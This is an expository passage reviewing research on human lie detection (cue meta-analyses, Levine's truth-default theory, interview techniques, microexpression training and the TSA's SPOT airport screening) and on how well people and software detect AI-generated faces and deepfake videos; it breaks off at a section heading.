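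Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, examined the published estimates and ran simulations. He concluded that publication bias, small studies and small numbers of estimates per cue may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. With only slight publication bias, a literature much like the existing one could arise even if no cue worked. The most studied cues also tended to look weakest. Hartwig and Bond's figures show a similar pattern. Seeming indifferent has the largest correlation with lying of the cues they list, 0.45, but that figure rests on 100 speakers. The correlations for eye contact and length of answer are close to zero, and each rests on more than 1,400 speakers.

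Some cues may be real even if their effects are inflated, but Luke's analysis makes it unwise to pick the cue with the largest reported effect and teach it to police officers. Hartwig and Bond's 0.36 could also be too high if formulas that predicted lying well were more likely to be published, in which case behaviour is an even poorer guide than they thought.

The 54% figure is better supported. More than a third of the documents that Bond and DePaulo collected were unpublished, and accuracy was about the same in those (53.8%) as in the published ones (53.2%).

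### How lies come to light

Levine uses his truth-default theory to explain how people catch liars even though demeanour is so uninformative. He argues that people usually assume others are honest but give up that assumption when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts known facts, a warning from someone else or a suspicious manner. If the prompt is strong enough, they look for evidence, and the evidence exposes the lie.

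The default makes sense if most of what people hear is true. Using the averages from Bond and DePaulo's collection, the expected accuracy in any setting is:

accuracy = 61% × share of truths + 47% × share of lies

The average judge will be right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten is a lie, but only about 48% of the time if nine in ten are. Someone who believed everybody would score 90% in the first case, but would be wrong about every lie. Most laboratory experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths and tell people to judge each one, so they are a poor guide to how trust works in daily life. To address this problem, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of Levine's theory, focusing on truth bias, the effects of equal numbers of lies and truths, and the tendency to judge truths more accurately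 than lies.

The formula assumes that judges stay equally trusting whatever proportion of statements are lies. Bond and DePaulo think this is unlikely, because people have some idea of where to expect lies. Liars also have some idea of where people will trust them, and can choose their targets accordingly.

Levine also suggests an explanation for the 54%, which is that most liars give nothing away and a few are transparent. If about one liar in seven were obvious to everyone, and judges treated the rest exactly as they treat honest speakers, they would label about 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, as they do in Bond and DePaulo's collection. The same percentages would also result if all liars gave a little away, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

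When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, few mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. Most described physical evidence or information from other people, and the discovery had often taken days, weeks or months. This fits Levine's theory, although the study could cover only lies that people had discovered. People might also forget that an odd tone of voice first made them suspicious, and remember only the bank statement that confirmed the lie.

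In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (Blair, Levine and Shaw, 2010), judges who could compare a speaker's statements with background information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges without it. The experimenters had chosen information that was useful for detecting lies, so the 75% reflects accuracy with good context. In real life, judges may have less context, or a liar may have supplied it.

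Questioning can produce signs of lying that would not otherwise appear. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, some volunteers stole a wallet from a briefcase and others handled the briefcase innocently. When the interviewer began by saying that the volunteer's fingerprints were on the briefcase, both groups gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something else, and judges could not tell them apart. When the interviewer did not mention the fingerprints and asked whether the volunteer had seen or touched a briefcase, the thieves often denied having been near it, which the interviewer knew was false. Hartwig and colleagues later taught this method to police trainees and had them interview suspects in a similar mock theft. The trained interviewers were right about 85% of the time, compared with about 56% for untrained interviewers.

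Other methods make lying harder. Vrij and colleagues asked people to tell their stories in reverse order, which is difficult for someone who remembers the events and more difficult for someone who is making them up. Judges did better with these accounts than with stories told in the normal order. Another approach uses memory aids from police interviews with witnesses. Prompts that help an honest person recall more details leave a liar with more to make up, so the difference in detail grows.

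Hartwig and Bond recommend interview methods such as withholding evidence or asking for a story backwards because they increase the difference between liars and truth-tellers. Training in cues only teaches people to look for a difference that is barely there. The interview methods don't make the interviewer better at reading faces. Withholding evidence works only if the interviewer has evidence that the liar doesn't know she has. Both methods also require the speaker to answer questions, so neither helps with a recording.

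## Microexpression training and airport behaviour screening

Microexpressions are facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and supposedly reveal concealed emotions. Paul Ekman thought that they were some of the best evidence of lying, but that people miss them because they are so brief. He developed a course to teach people to see them, and US officials made such training part of an airport screening programme that cost about $900 million in its first six years.

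### From a hidden feeling to an exposed lie

*Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) traces the idea of microexpressions to Haggard and Isaacs, who were studying films of psychotherapy sessions in the 1960s. When they ran the films slowly, they saw a patient's face change from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second. They could not see the change at normal speed. Ekman and Friesen took up the idea, and Ekman's popular books put the duration of a microexpression at 1/25 to 1/5 of a second.

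The usual explanation for microexpressions is that one area of the brain controls deliberate facial movements and another controls spontaneous ones. When someone feels afraid and tries to look calm, the two compete for the same muscles, and the fear may show briefly before the person suppresses it.

Using microexpressions to catch liars depends on three conditions, and each needs its own evidence. First, concealed emotion has to leak into brief expressions, and do so more often in liars than in honest people. Honest people also hide their feelings; a truthful passenger, for example, may be afraid of flying and embarrassed about it. Second, observers have to be able to learn to see these expressions. Third, seeing them has to make observers better at telling lies from truths. A trainee could become excellent at recognising microexpressions and still catch no more liars if few liars show them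 or if honest people show them just as often.

### How often liars show them

According to Matsumoto and Hwang, no peer-reviewed study published before 2008 measured microexpressions in people who were lying. That year, Porter and ten Brinke asked volunteers to respond to emotional pictures with either a genuine or a false expression. Only 22% of the volunteers showed any microexpressions, and microexpressions made up 2% of all the expressions studied. In later experiments, the same group found that microexpressions did not distinguish real from fake remorse, and that stronger emotions did not make them more useful.

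Ten Brinke and Porter also studied television appeals by people begging for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted half of these people of killing the relative. Few liars have more at stake, but microexpressions were rare and about equally common in the murderers and the innocent.

Matsumoto and Hwang think these studies defined microexpressions too narrowly by counting only expressions that lasted up to a fifth of a second. They point out that nobody had established that limit by measurement. The lower limit of 1/25 of a second is also doubtful, because Ekman and Friesen's original films ran at 24 frames per second, too slow to document an expression that short. Ordinary, unconcealed expressions last about half a second or more, so Matsumoto and Hwang counted anything up to half a second as a microexpression.

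They used videos of 77 people whom experimenters had assigned either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it. Before doing so, each person answered a guard's questions at a mock checkpoint. Those who convinced every interviewer earned extra money, and those who failed had to stay another hour and fill in a long questionnaire. Two expert coders, who did not know who was lying, recorded every emotional expression and its duration. The analysis covered the three questions that required the would-be thieves to lie. The table shows how many people produced at least one negative expression, such as fear or contempt. The last column gives the accuracy of calling those people liars and everyone else honest.

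| Duration of expression | Liars (of 40) | Truth-tellers (of 36) | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 seconds | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| Up to 0.30 seconds | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Up to 0.40 seconds | 12 | 0 | 63% |
| Up to 0.50 seconds | 19 | 3 | 68% |
| 0.50 to 6 seconds | 33 | 14 | 72% |

The experiment produced only one microexpression under Ekman's definition. An observer who noticed every negative expression lasting up to 0.30 seconds would have judged only 53% of the people correctly. With a limit of 0.50 seconds, the difference between liars and truth-tellers is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The hit rate is 48%, the false-alarm rate is 8%, and d' is about 1.3, far above the average of 0.24 for ordinary judges.

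But it's doubtful that the brevity of the expressions made the difference. Expressions of ordinary length classified people slightly better than the brief ones did. Matsumoto and Hwang reply that the longer expressions helped only because some lasted under a second, and that those lasting one to six seconds did not separate the groups significantly. But one second is twice their own limit for a microexpression, and they did this analysis after seeing the other results. A simpler reading is that when a guard questioned them, people about to steal something looked unhappier, often for less than a second.

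Matsumoto and Hwang acknowledge that combining all the negative emotions into one score can exaggerate differences, and call for larger studies with the analysis fixed in advance. The accuracy figures may also be too high for new speakers, because the researchers calculated them on the same people in whom they found the pattern. Matsumoto and Hwang both work for Humintell, a company that sells microexpression products, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) paid for the study. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication. The study provides evidence only for the first step. One of its coders had more than 35 years' experience, and nobody tested whether a checkpoint guard could have seen what the coders saw.

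### Learning to see them

Ekman released the Micro-Expressions Training Tool (METT), a computer course, in 2002. It opens with a test of 12 faces that each briefly show an emotion. The trainee chooses from seven answers: happiness, sadness, surprise, contempt, disgust, fear or anger. Training exercises follow, and then another test to measure improvement.

Hurley, a researcher at TSA, found that training helped people recognise microexpressions, especially when a knowledgeable instructor combined description, practice and feedback. She tested participants again three and six weeks after the training. This is good evidence for the second step, at least with prepared images. In the METT test, however, nobody is lying, and every face shows an emotion that the trainee has to name. Her score therefore doesn't measure how often she would see fear in a face that showed none.

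For the third step, Ekman could point to two studies in which people who were good at identifying microexpressions also tended to be good at detecting lies. A 2009 experiment at the University of York tested this link again and added subtle expressions, in which an emotion moves only part of the face. Twenty people watched a film of surgery and a film of Hawaiian landscapes. They described one truthfully and lied about the other, describing surgery as a beach or a beach as surgery. Other volunteers then judged one description from each speaker and took the METT test and a similar test of subtle expressions. The researchers analysed results from 23 judges, after excluding seven who knew some of the speakers.

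The judges were right about 64% of the speakers who had just watched surgery, but only 36% of those who had watched the beach. Judges who were better at recognising subtle expressions were more accurate with the surgery group (a correlation of 0.46), while METT scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The researchers took the 64% as support for Ekman's theory, reasoning that people who have just watched surgery have strong feelings to leak.

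Judges apparently went by the subject of the story, which would also explain these numbers. Accuracy was about the same for truths and lies within each group, so judges must have believed roughly 64% of the descriptions of surgery and roughly 36% of the descriptions of a beach, regardless of what the speaker had seen. Their overall accuracy was exactly 50%. The correlation with subtle expressions may have the same cause. Judges who scored well on that test did somewhat worse with the beach group (−0.34, just short of significance), as they would if they had relied more on the subject than other judges did.

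To show that training works, researchers have to train some people and not others, so a correlation could not have shown it anyway. Sarah Jordan, Maria Hartwig and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2019, when METT had been available for 17 years. The University of Huddersfield's *Study finds flaws in leading security lie detection training tool* describes it as the first known full test of METT for lie detection.

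Researchers randomly assigned 90 students at an American university to take METT, a bogus course or no training. The bogus course tested whether any benefit came from METT's content or just from taking a course. Each student then judged five videos from earlier research on deception. Those who had taken METT did no better than the other two groups, and slightly worse than chance.

This is a small experiment. If the groups were equal, each had 30 students who made 150 judgements in total. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is then about 11 percentage points, even if all the videos were equally difficult. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement from 54% to 60%, but probably not one from 54% to 75%. Jordan and her colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the results fit "no benefit" and "some benefit". Unlike an ordinary significance test,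 it can provide evidence that a course has no benefit. But having only 450 judgements still limits the strength of that evidence, and the result depends on how large a benefit the researchers consider plausible.

The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement on videos like these, but not a small one. The rarity of microexpressions is a stronger reason to doubt METT, because even perfect recognition would help little if most liars don't show any.

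### What other training achieves

Researchers have tried many other ways of teaching people to detect lies. A meta-analysis of 30 experiments from 1981 to 2011, with 3,614 participants, found that trained judges scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on average than untrained ones. In a typical experiment, each judge heard about 20 statements, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The average gain was therefore roughly four points, enough to raise someone's accuracy from 54% to 58%.

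The content of the training mattered considerably. Courses on what liars say, such as how detailed and logically structured their stories are, raised scores by 0.65 standard deviations, or about seven points. Courses on face, body and voice raised them by 0.28. Telling people whether each answer was right or wrong raised them by 0.19, and most of that came from a single experiment. This fits the evidence that a speaker's words are more informative than their demeanour.

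In the 11 experiments that reported lies and truths separately, trained judges caught more lies (a gain of 0.42) but were hardly any better at recognising truths (0.06). What the courses taught explains part of this difference. Courses that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 and barely changed accuracy on truths. Courses that taught signs of honesty improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25.

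The averages show no matching loss on the other kind of statement, which suggests that the courses did more than make judges more suspicious or more trusting. But they come from only four to six experiments for each kind of course, and most researchers did not report enough data to calculate response bias. Bias can shift on its own. In a separate pair of experiments, Masip and colleagues taught people useless signs of either lying or honesty, and the trainees became much more likely to give whichever answer they had been taught to look for.

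The true gains may be smaller than these averages. Published experiments found an improvement of 0.37, compared with 0.20 in unpublished ones. Results also varied widely, and some trained groups did worse than untrained ones. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no detectable benefit.

### Behaviour screening at US airports

TSA, which screens passengers at American airports, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in October 2003. A pilot at several New England airports examined whether officers could carry out the procedure, but not whether it identified dangerous people. TSA introduced SPOT at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, and the programme cost about $200 million a year. These figures are from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office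 (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

Two officers watched the queue and chatted briefly with passengers. According to TSA, an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. Officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, along with related indicators, and used a points system to decide whom to stop. A passenger who scored too many points had to undergo a pat-down and bag search while the officers made casual conversation and kept watching. This took 13 minutes on average. If the passenger then accumulated more points, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police. TSA kept most of the signs secret, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) mentions how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open.

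GAO's first audit of the programme, *Aviation Security* (2010), found that TSA had introduced SPOT across the country without first establishing that it had a scientific basis. In a passage of the audit quoted by the Cato Institute, TSA argued that nobody had rigorously validated any other large screening programme of this kind either. Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not be Effective Says GAO* (2010) reported that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports where SPOT officers were on duty. By itself this is weak evidence against SPOT, since those people may have had nothing to hide on those trips.

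In April 2011 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on the criticism that TSA had put SPOT into use without validating it, according to the charter in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Behavioral Science and Security* (2011). Ekman (2011) testified as president of the Paul Ekman Group, the company that sells his training. Hartwig, who later helped test METT, also testified. Ekman objected that her research concerned lies with little at stake and so had "little relevance to my work or to the situation faced in SPOT", as reproduced in TSA's *Answers to Questions from House Hearing on Behavioral Science and Security*. The objection is fair for many laboratory experiments, but Bond and DePaulo found accuracy close to 50% for high-stakes lies too, and the murderers who appealed on television showed no more microexpressions than innocent relatives did.

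### The first study of whether it worked

That same month the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a contractor's study. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked using SPOT with 71,589 picked at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition, which could include carrying forged documents or being arrested.

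GAO reanalysed the data and found that the comparison wasn't fair. The officers who searched the passengers knew which ones SPOT had selected, and may have searched them more thoroughly. Passengers picked by SPOT also began the search with the points that had got them stopped, whereas those picked at random began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group was more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested. Most of the SPOT passengers who were arrested had outstanding warrants, were drunk or disorderly, or were suspected of entering the country illegally, none of which shows an intention to attack an aircraft.

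The two samples also differed in timing. Officers collected 61% of the random sample between July and September, but only 33% of the SPOT sample. The mix of travellers changes over the year, so the season could explain part of the difference between the groups.

A 2010 study of a similar programme in another country shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than randomly selected passengers, but no more likely than passengers with similar physical characteristics. The researchers concluded that the original result had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

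GAO also found that SPOT officers differed widely in how often they referred passengers for extra screening. Over two years, their rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours worked. Some of this may reflect different crowds at different airports, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. GAO also cited a RAND report which found that frame-by-frame video analysis could link microexpressions to deception, but that it took far too long for a person to do live at a checkpoint.

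### How SPOT ended

GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had valid evidence. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list of behavioural signs from 94 to 36 and eventually gave GAO 178 sources to support them.

GAO checked all 178 sources and found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research without presenting any original findings. The other 20 were original studies, but five fell below accepted research standards and 12 were not relevant to the signs TSA cited them for. The remaining three together supported eight of the 36 signs, leaving 28 without valid evidence.

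TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million into ordinary passenger screening, according to GAO, whose recommendation was one of several reasons for the cuts. TSA may not have given up watching passengers' behaviour, because GAO still advises it in a closing note to limit spending on this until it has evidence.

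TSA had spent about $490 million on SPOT by the end of fiscal 2010, before the first study of whether it worked came out. An institution can pay for this kind of screening for years without noticing that no one has tested it, partly because arrests go on record and missed threats usually don't. GAO concluded that the 2011 data could not show either that the signs worked or that they didn't.

One of the study's advisers suggested a simple way to make the test fairer, which was to have some officers select the passengers and others search them, so that those searching could treat everyone alike. TSA planned further trials in 2015, but when GAO reviewed airport security measures in 2017, ten years after SPOT's national launch, TSA still had no data on whether behaviour detection was effective.

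## AI-generated faces and video

Some AI-generated faces differ from real faces in ways that ordinary people can see, but viewers take the differences as signs of a real person. This is nearly the reverse of the problem in lie detection, where liars give few signs and the people judging them use those signs fairly sensibly.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

Much of the later work builds on Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid's experiment in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022). They matched each face generated by StyleGAN2 to a photograph of a real person. The photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, and of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. Each of 315 participants judged 128 faces, and on average they were right 48.2% of the time. Another 223 people rated the AI faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real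 ones. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* called the AI faces "nearly indistinguishable" from real ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a vague sense of unease is therefore no use as a warning.

The 48.2% accuracy, which is close to chance, averages two different results. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data by the race of the face. With non-White faces, participants judged 50.5% of the AI faces and 51.3% of the real ones to be human, so they couldn't tell them apart. With White faces, the figures were 69.5% for AI and 52.2% for real (a hit rate of 30.5%, a false-alarm rate of 47.8% and an average d' of −0.59). As with GPT-4.5, people noticed a difference but mistook which was human. Miller and colleagues use the term "hyperrealism" for this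 tendency to judge some AI faces to be real more often than photographs of real people.

A new group of 124 White Americans then judged the White faces, with each person seeing 50 AI faces and 50 real ones. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. When someone called a face fake, the odds that it was fake therefore fell by about 30% (a likelihood ratio of about 0.7). Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, while four of the five most often judged to be AI were real people. Participants who made more mistakes on AI faces also tended to be more confident about them (a correlation of 0.39).

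### Why an average face passes for human

Psychologists sometimes picture faces as points in a space, with one dimension for each way faces vary. Most faces lie near the centre, where they look familiar and attractive but are easy to confuse and forget. Distinctive faces lie further out. A generator learns what is most common in its training photographs, so Miller and colleagues predicted that its faces would be closer to the centre than real ones.

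To test this, they asked 610 people to rate the same 200 faces. Each person rated one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry or how alive the eyes looked, without knowing that any of the faces were artificial. People did rate the AI faces as more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. The researchers then used the lens model, which Hartwig and Bond had applied to lying, to compare the differences between the AI and real faces with the earlier participants' judgments.

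Viewers erred mainly by taking well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces for human and memorable ones for AI, when the opposite was closer to the truth. They correctly treated attractiveness, symmetry and very consistent lighting as signs of AI, but these cues had only about half as much influence on their judgments as the mistaken ones. They made no significant use of averageness, which would have helped. Smooth skin strongly inclined them to answer "AI", but it did not reliably make them more or less accurate.

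Dawel later claimed that untrained viewers take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person. The 2023 study, which she worked on, complicates that claim because both qualities made viewers more suspicious. But the analysis measured the effect of each quality with the others held constant, so an attractive face that is also well proportioned could still pass as human.

A simple machine-learning program that used only the 14 average ratings for each face correctly classified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones, a d' of about 3.1. This shows that StyleGAN2 faces contain cues that people can perceive. One trained viewer might still not reach the program's 94% accuracy, because the program had ratings from about 300 people for every face, and averaging them removes much of the error in any one person's impression.

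Miller and colleagues attribute the difference between White and non-White faces to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. The program had fewer examples of other groups, so it may have learned their typical features less well. This explanation fits the results but is still an inference, and the researchers suggest testing it directly by comparing generators trained on different mixtures of faces. The viewers' race probably doesn't explain the difference, because White and non-White participants in Nightingale and Farid's experiment did not differ significantly in their judgements of the White faces.

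### Brain activity and older viewers

Natalie Ebner, a psychologist at the University of Florida, also attributes hyperrealism to averageness. Her team scanned the brains of 126 people aged 18 to 89 as they looked at 40 real and 40 AI-generated faces, according to the university's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (November 2026). Younger and older adults both rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, and the bias was stronger in older adults.

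The anterior insula, a region that helps the brain pick out important or suspicious information, was less active when participants looked at AI faces than at real ones. Ebner says the muted response "directly tracks with people thinking the fake faces are more real". This doesn't show that the muted response causes the mistake, because a face with few distinctive features might both look real and give the insula less to respond to. Insula activity also doesn't explain the effect of age, because it did not differ significantly between the younger and older groups.

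*People frequently perceive AI-generated faces as more authentic than real faces* (Dolan, 2023) describes an earlier study in which brain activity distinguished AI faces from real ones better than chance, even when participants could not say which were which. Together with the negative d' values, this suggests that viewers register a difference without knowing what it means.

### Why the generator matters

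Until StyleGAN2, each generation of AI-generated faces tended to be harder to spot than the last. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a literature review, includes an experiment in which people were better at spotting faces from older programs than faces from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. Since then, some results have found newer faces harder to spot, and others have found them easier.

Ivory and colleagues (2026) used faces from a diffusion model, and their volunteers showed no hyperrealism. The real faces looked more average than the generated ones, so anyone who had learned from StyleGAN2 to suspect average-looking faces would have suspected the real ones. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that cues that worked on GAN faces may not work on faces from newer generators.

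But faces from diffusion models aren't always easier to identify as fake. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT real photographs and asked it for new, fictional people with the same gender, ethnicity, lighting and background. They say ChatGPT used a diffusion model to make the images. Their 110 participants identified only 20% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 38% of the real photographs, so hyperrealism was as strong as with StyleGAN2. The photographs came from Nightingale and Farid's collection, which has equal numbers from four ethnic groups. Hyperrealism can therefore appear in a mostly non-White set, though there could be differences between groups within the overall figure. The researchers also adjusted the fakes' colour, brightness and blur to match the photographs, which may have removed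 a polished look that makes some ordinary ChatGPT images recognisable.

The choice of real photographs also matters. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) compared AI faces from a commercial website with photographs from a research database. All the faces were White and were shown in greyscale with the hair cropped out. The 54 participants correctly identified 64.9% of the AI faces and 64.7% of the real ones, and showed no bias towards either answer. They had also rated the AI faces a full point more attractive on a seven-point scale. That difference could have helped them tell the faces apart, and it depends as much on who posed for the database as on the generator. In a memory test, they remembered the AI faces better than the real ones, whereas Miller and colleagues' raters had found AI faces less memorable.

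| Study | AI faces | Fakes flagged | Real faces flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2, White | 30.5% | 47.8% | −0.59 |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2, non-White | 49.5% | 48.7% | 0.02 |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White | 34.1% | 48.9% | −0.49 |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, four ethnic groups | 20% | 38% | −0.50 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Commercial website, White | 64.9% | 35.3% | 0.76 |
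| Ivory and colleagues | Diffusion model | 57% | 26% | 0.85 |

A pooled average of these results would come out near zero, although only one of the six groups was actually guessing.

### Faces that the viewer knows

Participants in the studies so far were judging strangers' faces. People are much better at recognising faces they know, so they might also notice when a picture of a familiar person is slightly wrong. Kramer and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT produce new pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. The 115 participants correctly identified 32% of the fakes but also labelled 30% of the real photographs as fake, which is barely better than guessing.

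People were better at accepting real photographs of celebrities they knew well, but slightly worse at catching fakes. The researchers estimated that accuracy on real photographs rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar, while the share of fakes caught fell from 34% to 29%. These figures imply that familiarity improved people's overall ability to tell real from fake, with d' rising from about −0.2 to 0.25. The drop in fakes caught is discouraging for anyone who expects to recognise a fake picture of a friend, although knowing someone in person is different from having seen their films.

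Participants did better when they could compare pictures than when they relied on memory. When 127 other participants saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, they caught 56% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 38% of the real pictures, a d' of 0.46. People don't get such labels outside the laboratory. In a final experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one, if any, was fake. They were right 41% of the time. Half of the sets contained no fake, so someone who always answered "all real" would have scored 50%. Kramer and colleagues instead compare the 41% with 25%, the result of picking at random among the four possible answers. When a set did contain a fake, participants picked it out only a third of the time.

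### People and software on still faces and video

A moving face has more chances to show errors than a still one, and *Is this real?*, by Didem Pehlivanoglu, Ebner and colleagues, tested people and software on both. In the still-image test, 2,203 students rated 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. They called 31% of the fakes and 33% of the real faces fake, so they could hardly tell them apart. The better of two detection programs correctly classified 97% of each kind. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models that can interpret images now also outperform young adults at spotting AI portraits, though not at judging how confident to be.

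Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of which were manipulated. They caught 50% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the real clips, a d' of about 0.67. The better video-detection program flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the real clips, so its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 63% for the students.

This doesn't show that people are generally better than software at judging video. The researchers chose programs that had not trained on that collection of clips, and they acknowledge that other programs might have done better. The students may also have done better on video because the fakes were easier to spot, rather than because the faces moved. The still faces were entirely synthetic, and the researchers had discarded any with visible flaws. The clips came from a collection published in 2020, and most or all of the fakes put a new face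 onto real footage. Ebner told Science News, in *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, that her team was still investigating what people pick up on.

The choice of clips can change the answer, even within one collection. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 166 clips from the same 2020 collection, in which people did significantly better than chance. A second team used 11 of those clips and did not find that people beat chance. In a third experiment, participants answered questions about how likeable a clip was before learning that it might be fake, and were only 51% accurate.

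### How something is said, or what is said

Groh and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the same speeches in different formats. They used 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. For the fabricated speeches, a voice actor read the invented words and software altered the politician's lips to match. In the first of five experiments, 501 participants judged speeches in every format, knowing that half were fake and learning after each answer whether they were right. The researchers also put the test on a public website, where 41,313 people took it.

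| Format | Recruited participants | Website visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% (69% with subtitles) | 65% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

With both picture and sound, the recruited participants correctly identified 87% of the fakes and 85% of the real speeches, a d' of about 2.2, which is far higher than almost any other result for unaided viewers. Sound helped more than the picture, but participants did better with silent video than with a transcript. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

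Much of this depended on the actor's voice, which participants were comparing with two of the most familiar voices in America. In the second experiment, 302 people judged versions with better lip movements. They caught 83% of the fakes with the actor's voice, but only 72% of those with a synthetic copy of the politician's voice. They wrongly flagged 14% of the real speeches, so d' was about 2.0 with the actor's voice and 1.7 with the synthetic one. Participants still did better with video than with text in the third experiment, which had 1,006 participants and used only synthetic voices. Compared with a transcript, video with sound raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on fakes and 12 on real speeches.

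The third experiment also varied the proportion of fakes. Some participants saw four fakes among 20 speeches and others saw 16, but nobody told them the proportion. Those who saw mostly fakes were about six percentage points less likely to recognise a fake and seven points more likely to accept a real speech. They became more trusting when fakes were more common, whereas a rational judge would become more suspicious. Perhaps they compared each speech with the others they had seen, so that a moderately odd one seemed normal among many odd ones.

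These findings do not necessarily contradict Levine's view that people catch lies through content and context, and seldom through manner. A liar's manner is real human behaviour, whereas the mouth and voice in these clips came partly from software and an impersonator, which left flaws to notice. Participants who read transcripts had no known facts to check them against, so they could only judge whether the words sounded like Trump or Biden.

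The fourth experiment comes closest to showing how convincing video affects a listener. Groh and colleagues took 16 real speeches, replaced the sound in some cases with a voice actor reading the same words, and asked 206 people whose voice they were hearing. With sound alone, participants caught the actor about 85% of the time and wrongly suspected the politician 24% of the time. When they also saw the genuine footage, those figures fell to 75% and 16%. Their d' was about 1.7 in both cases, so seeing a familiar face speak made them no better at recognising the voice but more inclined to believe it was the politician's.

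In the fifth experiment, the researchers didn't mention fakes to the 200 participants. They asked only what came to mind after each item and checked whether participants raised a suspicion themselves. Participants did so for 32% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. An unprompted suspicion was therefore worth taking seriously (the likelihood ratio is about 5), but about two-thirds of the fake videos raised none. For audio alone, the figures were 13% and 9%, so an unprompted suspicion about a voice is nearly useless as evidence that it is fake.

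### Home videos

Politicians at a lectern are easier to fake because they face the camera and keep fairly still, but most people's videos don't look like that. In early 2025 an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to fake a video of him chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces onto him, and detection software failed to spot the result. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) followed this up with CharadesDF, a collection of 500 real videos and 500 fakes. Volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped their faces using five publicly available programs.

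A hundred people each watched 60 of the videos, which lasted about 30 seconds, and were right 78.4% of the time. The published scores imply that they correctly identified roughly 78% of the fakes and 79% of the real videos, a sensitivity (d') of about 1.6. The 95 software detectors averaged 53.7%. On a second collection, made from more professional YouTube footage, another hundred people scored 74.3% and the software scored 61.0%.

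People did no worse on shaky home footage than on better-quality video, and possibly slightly better. One explanation is that face-swapping programs make errors when a cup passes in front of the mouth or the head turns away, and that people notice them, but the study didn't test this directly. On the YouTube collection, accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. When groups of viewers were confident but wrong, they had usually accepted a fake as real, so even a viewer who feels sure that a video is genuine has reason to be cautious.

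### Newer generators and video calls

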